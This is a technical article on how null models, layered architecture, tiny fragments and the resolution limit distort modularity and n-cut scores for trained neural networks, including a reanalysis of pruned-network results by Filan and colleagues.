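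The formula applies to graphs whose edges all have weight 1. It predicts the direction of the L1 anomaly but not its size, because scattering a few very heavy weights also breaks the graph into pieces.

### Shuffles that preserve the number of connections

A fairer baseline keeps the unequal degrees and randomises everything else. For a pruned network, the simplest approach is to swap connections within each weight matrix:

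1. Pick two non-zero weights in the same matrix, one from neuron A to neuron X and the other from B to Y.
2. Check that A has no connection to Y and B has none to X. If either connection exists, pick again.
3. Move the first weight to the connection from A to Y, and the second to the connection from B to X.
4. Repeat until the wiring is thoroughly mixed.

Each swap of connections preserves every neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), which studies the wiring of an insect larva's brain, sets a target of ten swaps per connection. The standard network of Filan and colleagues has about 40,000 connections after pruning, so it would need about 400,000 swaps, which takes little computation.

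Swaps have to stay within one matrix because the usual procedure, which swaps any two edges in the graph, would join neurons in the same layer or in distant layers. Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework*, similarly call the standard null model "far too liberal" for brains because random rewiring creates many more long connections than a real brain could sustain.

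An apparent effect of wiring can disappear when the comparison networks keep each neuron's number of connections. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks with the wiring of a real nervous system, which at first seemed to have an advantage over randomly wired ones. The advantage vanished when they were compared with rewired networks in which each neuron kept its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections.

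But swapping has two limitations for weight graphs. It does nothing to an unpruned network, because step 2 always fails when all the connections exist. It also doesn't preserve each neuron's degree, meaning its total connection weight. In step 3, neuron A keeps its total outgoing weight, but X loses one incoming weight and gains another. Papers on brain networks still often call this method degree-preserving, because they use "degree" for the number of connections and "strength" for their total weight.

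### Shuffles that preserve total weight

Preserving neuron degrees in a weighted graph requires preserving the row and column sums of each matrix of absolute weights. Each row or column holds all of one neuron's connections to an adjacent layer, so fixing these sums fixes every neuron's degree.

We can randomize the weights while keeping every row and column sum exactly the same by changing four weights at a time. We pick two rows and two columns, add a random amount to two diagonally opposite entries, and subtract it from the other two, without letting any entry fall below zero. For example, if the first row contains 5 and 1 and the second contains 2 and 4, a change of 1 can turn the first row into 6 and 0 and the second into 1 and 5. Both rows still add up to 6, and the columns still add up to 7 and 5. Many such changes produce a random matrix with the same sums, even for an unpruned network.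 *Constrained randomisation of weighted networks* (Ansmann and Lehnertz, 2012) also uses a long series of random changes to generate networks with fixed degrees.

The drawback is that the weights themselves change. A few heavy weights may become many moderate ones, and a pruned network will lose its zeros unless we change only existing connections. Uneven weights raise Q*, so this adds another difference between the trained network and its baseline.

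The alternative is to keep the exact set of weights and match the degrees as closely as possible. Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues (2024), in *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, do this in two stages:

1. Rewire the network by swapping connections, as above.
2. Pick two connections at random and consider exchanging their weights. Make the exchange if it brings the degrees closer to the original ones, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Repeat many times.

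For directed networks, the incoming and outgoing totals are matched separately, as a layered network requires. On four maps of human brain wiring, the correlation between original and randomised degrees averaged at least 0.996. An older method, from *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011), assigns the heaviest weights to the connections where the two neurons' remaining totals are largest. It reaches correlations above 0.9 for networks of at least 100 nodes.

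Checking how well a null model preserves the degrees is worthwhile, because shortcuts can fail badly. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) tested a faster version of the older method that ranks the connections only once instead of after every placement. The resulting degrees had a correlation of only 0.876 with the original ones, compared with 0.9998 for annealing. Annealing took about 0.3 seconds for each random network of 83 nodes. It would take longer for the standard network of Filan and colleagues, which has 1,818 nodes, but generating 50 random versions should still be feasible.

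A stricter null model can make a result stronger. Milisav and colleagues applied their method to 37 real networks, mostly social ones. For 97% of them, the random networks had lower modularity when they preserved each node's total connection weight as well as its number of connections. This agrees with Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, in which restoring the hubs lowers the Q* that chance can produce. A trained network may therefore look more modular against a degree-preserving null model than against a layerwise shuffle.

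A degree-preserving baseline is the obvious way to test whether unequal degrees caused the anomaly in the L1 networks. If they did, the baseline should have an n-cut close to 10.063 instead of 2.72. However, the annealing method works less well for networks with very few connections or very uneven weights, and pruned L1 networks probably have both. An analyst would therefore need to report how closely the baseline's degrees match those of the original network.

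### When the modules are hubs

Degree-preserving null models can also hide real structure. In the four-by-four layer, the 2 × 2 block has row and column sums of 2, 2, 0 and 0. The block is the only one of the 1,820 placements with those sums, so every degree-preserving shuffle would return the original layer, and the block could never score above its baseline. The four separate pairs couldn't either, because all 24 placements with one connection per neuron have the same Q* of 0.75.

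This is reasonable if the degrees are an accident of training. But if a few neurons have high degrees because they work together on something important, their many connections to each other are part of the structure we want to find, and the null model treats them as given.

Kojaku and Masuda (2017), in *Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network*, prove that when any network is divided into a core of well-connected nodes and a periphery of all the others, the core cannot have more internal connections than the degrees predict while the periphery has fewer. The degrees fix the total number of edge ends in each part. If the core has more internal connections than expected, it must have fewer connections to the periphery, so the periphery must have more internal connections than expected, by the same amount.

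In the karate club network, a standard algorithm finds a core whose members have many connections to each other, but fewer than the null model predicts from their degrees. The core's internal edges have 10 ends, compared with an expected 26.25. The periphery's internal edges have 38 ends, compared with an expected 54.25, which is the same shortfall of 16.25.

A hub module can still stand out if it is part of a larger network. *Constraints on Meso-Scale Structure in Complex Networks* (2024) gives a condition for a core and periphery that have no connections to the rest of the network, with no connections within the periphery. The number of edge ends inside the core times the number in the rest of the network must exceed the square of the number of edges between core and periphery. If the core has 50 internal edges and 200 edges to the periphery, the rest of the network needs more than 200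 edges.

One precaution is to check how much of the network a degree-preserving shuffle can change. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* reports this check for a null model that also keeps the connections between cell types. The shuffles displaced 83.5% of the connections, and fewer than 0.01% were frozen. In the 2 × 2 block, all the connections are frozen. If the heaviest connections of a trained network hardly move, a score equal to the baseline doesn't show that the network has no modules.

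### Tiny groups with near-zero n-cuts

Neurons with very low degrees cause a different problem, which affects the n-cut much more than Q. In the n-cut, a group of three neurons counts as much as a group of a thousand, whereas a tiny group can hardly change Q.

Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, work out the effect for small branches attached to a graph by one edge. A branch of g nodes without loops has g − 1 internal edges and therefore 2g − 1 edge ends, only one of which leads out. Its share of outgoing weight is 1/(2g − 1), or 0.09 for six nodes. In a graph with two real modules of equal size, where connections are three times as likely inside a module as between modules, a quarter of each module's weight leads out. Even a three-node branch, at 0.20, has a smaller outgoing share than that. Zhang and Rohe also prove that the number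 of such branches in a large sparse random graph grows in proportion to the graph's size.

Suppose the search divides the standard network into 12 groups, 11 of which are branches of six neurons each. Each branch contributes 1/11 to the n-cut, so together they contribute 1, and the remaining group adds almost nothing. The total of about 1 would suggest a highly modular network, although more than 1,700 of its 1,818 neurons are in one group.

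In a weighted graph, the branches don't need to be sparse. Suppose an L2 penalty has shrunk all the weights of two neurons until the connection between them is 0.001 and their other connections add up to 0.00002. Only 1% of the pair's weight goes to other neurons, so the pair looks like an excellent module by n-cut, even though such weak neurons barely affect the output.

Filan and colleagues retrained some of their L2 networks because of groups like these, but they mention doing so only for trained networks. Shuffles can also have detached groups, especially when a few heavy weights dominate. Removing low scores only from the trained networks makes them look less modular by comparison. The shuffles of the pruned L1 VGG networks average 0.741, which is low enough to suspect that some of them had detached groups.

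Changing the clustering method avoids discarding any networks. Zhang and Rohe recommend adding a weak edge between every pair of nodes before clustering, with a weight equal to the average degree divided by the number of nodes. In a graph of 1,818 nodes with an average degree of 44, this raises the share of a six-node branch's edge weight that leaves the branch from 0.09 to 0.96, because the new edges far outweigh its few real ones. For a module containing half the nodes, the share rises only from 0.25 to 0.375, so the search now selects the module.

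Spectral clustering was tested with and without added edges on 37 real networks by hiding half of the edges, clustering the rest and checking the groups against the hidden half. The ordinary version sometimes returned groups that had no internal edges in the hidden half, which means it had fitted noise. The version with added edges returned more balanced groups and didn't overfit in this way. A comparison of trained and shuffled networks should therefore add edges to both in the same way, and listing group sizes next to each n-cut would show whether fragments still dominate the score.

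## How layered architecture produces modules without training

A layered network can have a high Q even if all its weights are equal. Neurons connect only to the layers next to their own, so a run of consecutive layers has many internal connections and few to the rest of the network.

Take a network of six equally wide layers in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer with the same weight. There are five weight matrices, each with a fifth of the total weight. If we cut the network in half, four matrices lie inside the halves and one connects them. Each half has half of the total degree, so

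Q = 4/5 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30

The neurons within a layer are interchangeable, so this network has no modules to find. Its modularity score still reaches 0.3, which many users take as a sign of real structure.

The problem is that the null model behind Q ignores the layers. When it rejoins this network's edge ends at random, half of the new edges skip at least one layer and 18% join two neurons in the same layer, neither of which is possible in the real network. Only the remaining 32% join neighbouring layers, so the null model predicts far too little weight within a group of consecutive layers.

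### Deeper networks score higher

Suppose a chain of equally wide layers has M weight matrices, and we divide it into k blocks of consecutive layers with equal total degree. The division cuts k − 1 matrices, so

Q = 1 − (k − 1)/M − 1/k

More blocks mean more cuts but a smaller expected share. The best number of blocks is about √M, which gives a Q of about 1 + 1/M − 2/√M. Guimerà and colleagues found almost the same result, 1 − 2/√S, for a ring of S nodes, each connected to its two neighbours. They note that random variation plays no part here, unlike in their random graphs. The ring scores high because its nodes don't connect to distant ones.

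This table gives the best score for groups made of whole layers:

| Weight matrices | Best number of blocks | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.465 |
| 20 | 4 or 5 | 0.599 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.737 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.810 |

Q* can be higher than this, because the best partition sometimes cuts through a layer. With five layers, the best whole-layer grouping scores 0.219. Splitting the middle layer evenly between the two groups makes them equal and raises the score to 0.25.

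### Why two or three layers score zero

A single pair of fully connected layers has no depth effect. Suppose one group contains a share σ of the neurons in the first layer and a share τ of those in the second, and the other group contains the rest. McDiarmid and Skerman (2026), in *On graphs with modularity zero or near-zero*, show that this partition scores

Q = −(σ − τ)²/2

which is never positive. They also show that a graph with a positive Q* always has some two-group partition that scores above zero. The pair of layers has none, so its Q* is 0.

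Adding a third layer does not change Q. Every neuron in the middle layer connects to every neuron in the outer two, so the outer layers together act as one side of a single fully connected pair. Depth therefore first raises Q at four layers, or three matrices, where Q is 1/6.

Q* is also zero if every layer connects to every other layer with equal weights. Mathematicians call such a graph complete multipartite and already knew that its modularity is zero, but McDiarmid and Skerman give a shorter proof. It relies on another way to write the score of two groups:

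Q = (4ab − c²)/(2L²)

Here a and b are the weights inside the two groups, c is the weight between them, and L is the total. For the six-layer chain, a and b are 2, c is 1 and L is 5, which gives 15/50 = 0.30 again. A graph has zero modularity if c is at least 2√(ab) for every division into two groups. The proof shows that this condition holds when every layer connects to every other. The condition fails in a chain because a cut between two layers severs only one matrix.

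Deleting any one edge from a fully connected pair of layers raises Q* from exactly zero to a positive value, provided each layer has at least two neurons. With two neurons in each layer, the three remaining edges form a path of four nodes, whose Q* is 1/6. The effect is negligible in larger layers. For two layers of 256 neurons, one missing edge raises Q* by less than 0.00004.

### Skip connections weaken the effect

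Networks with skip connections fall between the chain, where depth has its full effect, and the fully interconnected network, where it has none. Suppose the six layers also have full matrices of skip connections, with the same weights as the others. Cutting the network in half then gives these scores:

| Each layer connects to | Matrices | Matrices cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next layer | 5 | 1 | 0.30 |
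| The next two | 9 | 3 | 0.167 |
| The next three | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| All later layers | 15 | 9 | −0.10 |

Short skip connections reduce the score much less in deep networks. For a ring of S nodes that each connect to z neighbours on each side, Guimerà and colleagues give a Q* of about 1 − √(2(z + 1)/S). With 100 nodes, this is 0.80 for z = 1, 0.65 for z = 5 and 0.53 for z = 10. It reaches zero only at z = 49, when an edge joins nearly every pair of nodes.

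In many real image networks, skip connections add each channel's value to the matching channel in a later layer, so they contribute one edge per channel rather than a full matrix of edges. How much they reduce the depth effect depends on how much weight the graph gives those edges.

### The exception with two clusters

Depth probably explains an odd result in the study by Filan and colleagues. They repeated their experiments on pruned, fully connected networks with different numbers of groups. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, most networks were more modular than all 320 of their layerwise shuffles. With two groups, none of the 40 networks was. The average n-cuts were:

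| Condition | Trained | Layerwise shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.333 | 0.330 |
| MNIST, dropout | 0.332 | 0.323 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.319 | 0.313 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 0.312 | 0.312 |

Filan and colleagues conclude that their results probably hold for any number of groups that isn't too small, but they don't say why two is too small. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, uses their layer sizes of 784, 256, 256, 256, 256 and 10 and assumes all weights are equal.

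The first matrix then has 200,704 connections, the next three have 65,536 each, and the last has 2,560. If we cut after the first hidden layer, the front group has a total degree of 2 × 200,704 + 65,536 = 466,944. The back group has 332,800. The cut severs 65,536 connections, so

n-cut = 65,536/466,944 + 65,536/332,800 = 0.140 + 0.197 = 0.337

Q for this partition is 0.32. Cuts at the other layer boundaries have higher n-cuts:

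| Cut after | n-cut |
|---|---|
| Input layer | 1.335 |
| First hidden layer | 0.337 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.434 |
| Third hidden layer | 1.017 |
| Fourth hidden layer | 1.003 |

The reported scores, from 0.312 to 0.333, are all close to 0.337, so the two clusters were probably the front and the back of the network. A small discrepancy is expected because real weights aren't equal.

This would also explain why the trained networks didn't score better than their shuffles. The n-cut of a division between whole layers depends only on the total weight of each matrix. A layerwise shuffle leaves these totals unchanged, so the trained network and its shuffles must have the same n-cut for such a division. The averages differ by up to 0.009, which suggests that the search moved a few neurons across the boundary and that this lowered the n-cut slightly more in the shuffles.

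If this explanation is right, the test had almost no chance of finding two modules, because the front and back of the network made a better pair of groups than anything training had produced. The result is therefore not evidence that the networks lack two modules. Counting the neurons from each layer in each cluster would show whether the explanation is right.

### Depth in the scores of untrained networks

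The same cut accounts for the n-cuts of untrained networks with more groups. The n-cut equals the number of groups minus the sum of the shares of weight that stay inside each group. In the equal-weight network, 86% of the front block's weight stays inside it. If we split the block into two slices, each with half of every layer, 43% of each slice's weight stays inside that slice. The two shares still add up to 86%, but there is one more group, so the n-cut rises by 1.

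Dividing the network into 12 groups takes ten more slices beyond the front and back blocks, which gives an n-cut of 10.337. The untrained networks of Filan and colleagues scored between 10.2 and 10.4. The same calculation gives 2.337 for four groups, and the untrained networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* scored between 2.3 and 2.45.

The small convolutional networks are a useful check because their graph has three equally wide layers, which should produce no depth effect. Slicing the whole network into 12 groups gives an n-cut of 11, and the untrained networks scored between 10.90 and 10.95. Random variation in the starting weights could easily account for the difference.

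Layering lowers the n-cut of the fully connected networks by about 0.66, from 11 to 10.337, which is more than twice the 0.30 gap between the pruned MNIST networks and their shuffled versions. The architecture therefore affects the raw score more than the arrangement of the trained weights does.

It also suggests why the tests work with four or more groups. Four groups require slices as well as blocks, and the quality of a slice depends on which neurons connect strongly to each other. A layerwise shuffle destroys that pattern, so the trained network can score better than its shuffled versions.

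Filan and colleagues also scored six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, again with 12 groups:

| Network | Trained | Layerwise shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 |

The numbers in the VGG and ResNet names are layer counts, and within each family the deeper networks have lower n-cuts even after shuffling. The depth effect predicts this, but the networks also differ in other ways. For example, ResNet-50 uses a different kind of building block from the two smaller ResNets.

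Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low n-cut to its modular architecture, in which several branches run side by side. The shuffled networks support this, since they have the same architecture and an n-cut almost as low. They also keep the sizes of the weights, so weight sizes could contribute too. Either way, an investigator who compared only the trained networks would wrongly conclude that training had made Inception-V3 far more modular than VGG-16.

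### What layerwise shuffles can't test

Shuffling the weights within each layer preserves the network's depth, so comparing the trained network with its shuffled version removes most of the effect of depth. The comparison fails when the clusters are whole layers, as in the two-cluster case.

Training can also change the total weight in each matrix. If it halves all the weights in the middle matrix of the six-layer chain, cutting the network there gives a Q of 4/4.5 − 0.5 = 0.39, up from 0.30, and the n-cut falls from 0.40 to 0.22. The scores of the shuffles change by the same amount, so the trained network looks much more modular than its own initialisation but no more modular than the shuffles.

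Both comparisons are defensible. The front and back of the network are now more weakly connected to each other, which fits the definition of a module. But no group of neurons within a layer has become distinct from the rest, and such groups are usually what people hope to find. Reporting the total weight of each matrix would show which kind of change took place.

### Clustering within one layer

Clustering each layer separately also avoids the depth effect. Neurons in the same layer have no direct connections, so the graph needs another measure of how closely related they are.

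*Making Communities Show Respect for Order* (Vasiliauskaite and Evans, 2019) describes a method for grouping nodes in networks whose connections all run in one direction without loops, such as citations between papers. The method only groups nodes that have no path between them, giving priority to those with many neighbours in common. In a food web from Florida, it groups pinfish, parrotfish and manatees together because they eat similar things.

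For two nodes, the method counts the shared neighbours and subtracts the number expected by chance. A node's total, κ, is the sum of its counts with all nodes, itself included, and W is the sum of all the totals. The contribution of a pair is then

shared neighbours − κ₁κ₂/W

The pruned layer in the earlier example has two separate blocks, each with two inputs and two outputs. Inputs 1 and 2 are in the same block, so they share two neighbours. Each input has a total of 4 and W is 16, so the expected number of shared neighbours is 1 for any pair of inputs. Inputs 1 and 2 therefore contribute +1. Inputs 1 and 3 share no neighbours and contribute −1, so the method separates the inputs correctly.

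In a fully connected network, any neuron has a path to every neuron in later layers, so each group stays within one layer and depth can no longer create modules. In a heavily pruned network, some of those paths disappear, so a group could mix neurons from different layers unless the analyst forbids it.

The method's main drawback is that it can't return a module that spans several layers. A module running from input to output would appear as a separate group in every layer, and the analyst would have to match the groups afterwards. Replacing connections with counts of shared neighbours also discards information, as Barber (2007) warns in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*.

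### Null models for pairs of layers and directed networks

A more direct remedy is to correct the expected weight in Q, which is d₁d₂/2L for neurons with degrees d₁ and d₂, regardless of their layers.

Barber adapted the null model to bipartite networks, such as a pair of neighbouring layers, where nodes fall into two groups and edges only join nodes in different groups. The expected weight becomes d₁d₂/L for nodes on opposite sides and zero for nodes on the same side. The divisor is L instead of 2L because each edge end can join only the half of the ends that are on the opposite side.

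This is a clear improvement for a single pair of layers. If the layers are fully connected with equal weights, every partition scores zero, whereas ordinary Q gives negative scores to partitions whose modules contain different shares of the two layers. *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks* (2021) says the penalties for grouping nodes on the same side are meaningless and can produce misleading results. It also shows that a variant of the Louvain algorithm can maximise the corrected score. *Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard* (2013) proves that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, as it is for ordinary Q.

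But the correction doesn't remove the effect of depth. A whole chain of layers is also bipartite, with odd layers on one side and even layers on the other. For the six-layer chain cut in half, the expected share falls from 0.50 to 0.48, so the score rises from 0.30 to 0.32. The null model still allows an edge between the first layer and the last.

Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, accounted for the direction of connections by splitting each node's degree into an incoming and an outgoing part. The expected weight of a connection from one node to another is the outgoing degree of the first times the incoming degree of the second, divided by L.

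In a test on a random graph of 32 nodes, the two groups differed only in that edges between them tended to point from the first to the second. The undirected method couldn't find the groups, while the directed one misplaced a single node. Sensitivity to edge direction is unhelpful in a layered network, where all connections run forward by design. The six-layer chain again scores 0.32, because the null model still allows connections that run backwards or skip layers.

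### A null model that keeps the order of the layers

The depth effect disappears only if the null model keeps the order of the layers. Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random acyclic networks*, proposed a random graph in which each node has a fixed place in an order and keeps its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. The model joins the edge ends at random, but only in ways that respect the order. As *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (2009) points out, the order doesn't have to be one of time, so the order of layers works equally well.

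Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, extended the model to layers with several nodes and built a modularity score on it. They warn that with an ordinary null model, a score may be high merely because the real network has no loops and the random ones do. For neurons in neighbouring layers, their expected weight is

(outgoing degree of the first) × (incoming degree of the second)/W

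where W is the weight of all connections that cross the gap between the two layers. For neurons further apart, the formula also includes a factor for each layer in between, which depends on how many connections pass over that layer. If there are no skip connections, this factor is zero, so the model expects no connection at all.

In the standard network of Filan and colleagues with all weights equal to 1, the expected weights change as follows:

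| Pair of neurons | Actual weight | Expected by Q | Expected with ordered layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixel and first hidden layer | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Second and third hidden layers | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Input pixel and output | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

When the null model keeps the layers in order, the expected weight between layers matches the actual weight, so depth no longer counts as structure. Any grouping of whole layers scores exactly zero. In the six-layer chain cut in half, the expected share of weight inside the groups is now 0.80, the same as the actual share.

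The score can still detect modules that run through the layers. Suppose the six-layer network has two equal lanes, and a neuron's connections within its lane are three times as heavy as those to the other lane. Three-quarters of the weight lies inside the lanes, compared with an expected half, so the lanes score 0.25 with either null model. Cutting each lane into a front and a back half changes the scores in opposite directions:

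| Partition | Ordinary Q | Q with ordered layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 |
| Each lane cut in half | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |

A search for the highest ordinary Q would select the four fragments over the two real lanes. This may be why searches on such networks often return groups that span too few layers.

Without skip connections, the ordered score is an average of Barber's score over the matrices, weighted by each matrix's total weight, so large matrices count most. In the standard network with equal weights, the matrix from the input pixels has half of the total weight and therefore counts for half of the average. An analyst who wants every layer to count equally could first rescale each matrix to the same total weight.

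It's less clear how much the correction matters in practice. Speidel and colleagues tested it on citation networks and other ordered networks. Partitions found by maximising ordinary modularity, which ignores the order, scored almost as high on the new measure as partitions found by maximising the new measure directly. But papers can cite much older papers, so citation networks have many connections that skip layers. In a strict chain of layers, which has no such connections, the choice of null model can change a score from 0.30 to zero.

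The corrected score still needs a baseline, because the best partition of a layered network with random weights will also score above zero. The natural baseline is a set of networks with weights shuffled so that each neuron keeps its total incoming and outgoing weight, since the ordered null model assumes the same totals.

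## Module size, network size and the resolution limit

Maximising Q can miss a module just because the rest of the network is large. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed this in 2007, and the size below which modules can go undetected is called the resolution limit. The limit affects the list of modules more than the score, so a study can report a nearly correct Q* and still be wrong about how many modules there are.

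### Where the limit comes from

The limit follows from the formula that the Louvain algorithm uses. Merging two groups with total degrees d₁ and d₂ and weight w between them changes Q by w/L − d₁d₂/(2L²), where L is again the total edge weight. The change is positive whenever

w > d₁d₂/2L

The right-hand side is the weight expected between the two groups by chance. As the rest of the network grows, L grows and this expected weight shrinks towards zero. But if every edge has weight 1, two connected groups always have a weight of at least 1 between them. In a large enough network, a single edge therefore exceeds the expected weight, and merging the groups raises Q.

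Suppose two modules have l internal edges each, one edge between them and one edge each to the rest of the network. Each then has a total degree of 2l + 2, so a merger raises Q if

(2l + 2)²/2L < 1, which means l < √(L/2) − 1

In a large network this is practically √(L/2), the figure that people usually quote.

The standard example is a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. Within each group every node connects to every other (such a group is called a clique), and single edges join neighbouring cliques. Each clique has 10 internal edges and a total degree of 22, and the whole ring has 330 edges. Q expects 22²/660 = 0.73 edges between two neighbouring cliques, and there is one. So pairs of cliques score higher than single cliques:

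Single cliques: Q = 30 × [ 10/330 − (22/660)² ] = 0.909 − 0.033 = 0.876

Pairs of cliques: Q = 15 × [ 21/330 − (44/660)² ] = 0.955 − 0.067 = 0.888

With fewer than 22 cliques in the ring, single cliques would have scored higher than pairs. Adding more cliques makes the problem worse. By a formula from Good and colleagues, groups of three score higher than pairs once the ring has more than 66 cliques, and in a ring of 1,000 the highest-scoring groups contain ten cliques each.

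Whether maximizing modularity separates a module from its neighbors can also depend on parts of the network to which the module has few connections. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a graph with two cliques of 20 nodes and two of five, joined by single edges. The partition with the highest modularity merges the two small cliques, because the large ones raise the total to about 400 edges. If all four cliques had five nodes, the highest-modularity partition would keep them separate.

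The limit of √(L/2) is a best case because it assumes that the modules have almost no connections between them. More generally, merging two groups of equal total degree raises Q if the share of each group's weight that goes to the other exceeds the group's share of the network's total degree. A module with 1% of the total degree is therefore merged if more than 1% of its weight goes to another module of equal total degree.

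### The limit for networks of different sizes

If we count every weight as an edge of weight 1, the formula gives these limits for the standard MNIST network of Filan and colleagues and for a much larger network:

| Network | Connections | Resolution limit, in internal connections | Limit as a share of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, 90% pruned | 39,987 | 141 | 0.35% |
| MNIST network, unpruned | 399,872 | 447 | 0.11% |
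| Network with 100 billion equal weights | 100,000,000,000 | 224,000 | 0.0002% |

As a network grows, the resolution limit rises in absolute terms but falls as a share of the network. A module in which 12 neurons all connect to 12 neurons in the next layer has 144 connections, just above the limit for the pruned network. In the largest network, the same kind of module would need about 473 neurons in each layer to reach the limit, so a group of a few dozen would be far too small to find by maximising Q.

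A group that the search returns may be several modules merged into one. Fortunato and Barthélemy consider this most likely when the group has no more than about √(2L) internal edges, which is 283 in the pruned network.

*Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review, adds that if imperfect measurements put a few false edges in a graph, maximizing Q can merge two small, unrelated groups. A useless connection that happens to survive pruning could have the same effect.

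### Why dense networks may escape

Good and colleagues argue that the resolution limit arises because the weight between modules differs from what the null model expects, not because the modules are small. They show this by changing the ring of cliques so that each clique has a very light edge to all the other cliques instead of one edge to each neighbour. The total weight of each clique's outside edges stays at 2.

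With 30 cliques, the weight between any two of them is now 2/29 ≈ 0.07, far below the expected 0.73. Merging two would lower Q by 0.002, whereas in the ring it raised Q by 0.0008. Merging never raises Q, however many cliques are added, because the actual weight shrinks along with the expected weight. The resolution limit therefore no longer applies, even though every clique has the same internal and external weight as in the ring.

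An unpruned neural network can resemble this second graph. Suppose it consists of K equal lanes running from input to output, and connections inside a lane are r times as heavy as connections between lanes. Each lane sends 1/(r + K − 1) of its weight to each other lane and has 1/K of the total degree. Merging two lanes raises Q only if 1/(r + K − 1) is larger than 1/K, which requires r to be less than 1. So if connections are heavier inside lanes than between them, merging lanes never raises Q, even when there are hundreds of lanes.

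Pruning removes this protection. For two modules in the pruned MNIST network, each with 100 internal connections and a total degree of 202, Q's null model predicts about 0.51 connections between them. A single remaining connection is about twice that amount, which is enough to merge the modules. Since pruning removes the lightest weights first, few of the remaining connections are light enough to leave the modules separate. The resolution limit is therefore more likely to merge modules in pruned networks than in dense ones, even though √(L/2) is smaller for a pruned network.

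But dense networks aren't entirely safe, because layers also make the actual weights differ from the expected ones. Take six fully connected layers of 256 neurons, with all weights equal to 1 except in two modules. Each module has 20 neurons in the third layer and 20 in the fourth, and its internal connections have a weight of 3. The total weight between the two modules is 800, but the expected weight in Q is only about 740, partly because Q's null model wrongly allows connections to skip layers. Merging the modules therefore raises Q. Under the null model that keeps the layers in order, the expected weight is about 1,040, so the modules stay separate.

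Correcting for layers still doesn't remove the resolution limit. *Hierarchical Community Detection in Bipartite Networks* (2026) works out the limit for Barber's version of Q, whose null model allows connections only between the two sides of a bipartite network. Its example is a ring of 12 small blocks, each with two nodes on one side connected to two on the other. Treating each block as a module gives a score of 0.72, while merging the blocks into pairs gives 0.73. The score with ordered layers is an average of Barber's score over the weight matrices, so it can have the same problem.

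### Changing the resolution

The most popular remedy is to multiply the expected share by a number λ, called the resolution parameter:

Q(λ) = sum over groups of [ l/L − λ(d/2L)² ]

Ordinary Q has λ = 1. Raising λ penalizes large groups more, so the search returns smaller ones. Two groups merge only if the weight between them exceeds λ times the expected weight. In the ring of 30 cliques, single cliques score higher than pairs when λ is above 1/0.733 ≈ 1.36.

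A resolution parameter high enough to separate small modules can break up large ones. In *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) study a graph with two cliques of 13 nodes and a larger, randomly connected group whose nodes have about 100 edges each. Single edges join the three groups. The large group has no parts worth separating, but a search can always find a way to halve it that cuts fewer edges than a random division would.

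If the large group has 300 nodes, their formulas require a λ above 1.2 to keep the cliques apart and below about 0.9 to keep the large group whole, so no value does both. Ordinary Q merges the cliques and splits the large group. The two ranges stop overlapping once the large group has about 230 nodes. Enlarging the rest of the network doesn't help, because it raises both thresholds by the same factor.

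Lancichinetti and Fortunato also tested the remedy on artificial graphs of 10,000 nodes with built-in groups of between 10 and 1,000 nodes. The groups were well separated, with 10% or 30% of each node's edges leading outside its group. Yet at every λ, at least 10% of the nodes ended up in wrongly merged or split groups. A better search would not have helped, because the partitions found scored higher than the correct ones.

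When the groups were more alike in size, from 10 to 50 nodes or from 20 to 100, a well-chosen λ worked very well. Tuning λ is therefore reasonable for a network whose modules have similar sizes, but nobody knows whether the modules of trained neural networks do. A study can at least run the search at several values of λ and report which groups persist, provided it does the same for the baseline networks.

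Another approach drops the null model. The constant Potts model scores a group by counting its internal edges and subtracting a constant γ for every pair of nodes in it. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) describes such a method as "resolution-limit-free", which means that if we analyse some groups of the best partition on their own, the same groups are still the best partition. Merging two five-node cliques in the ring adds one edge and 25 pairs, so the method keeps them apart if γ is above 1/25 = 0.04, however large the ring is.

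But a fixed γ sets its own scale for groups. A random group of 200 nodes with five edges per node has 500 edges and 19,900 pairs. At γ = 0.04 it scores 500 − 796 = −296, while the same nodes score zero if each is its own group, so the method breaks the group up. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that this model also failed on their graphs with widely varying group sizes. They suspect that any method that optimises one score for the whole network will merge some groups and split others.

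Scores designed to avoid the resolution limit can fail in less predictable ways. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* tested a version of one such score, modularity density, that allows groups to overlap. On 27 of 32 artificial graphs with built-in groups, putting all the nodes in one group scored at least as high as the correct grouping. On other graphs, the score favoured groups that were too small.

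### Reweighting edges and splitting groups again

In *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting*, Berry, Hendrickson and colleagues (2009) keep ordinary Q but change the edge weights. They show that the resolution limit in a weighted network is about √(Lε/2), where ε is the weight of the heaviest edge between modules. If those edges can be made light enough, even very small modules can be detected.

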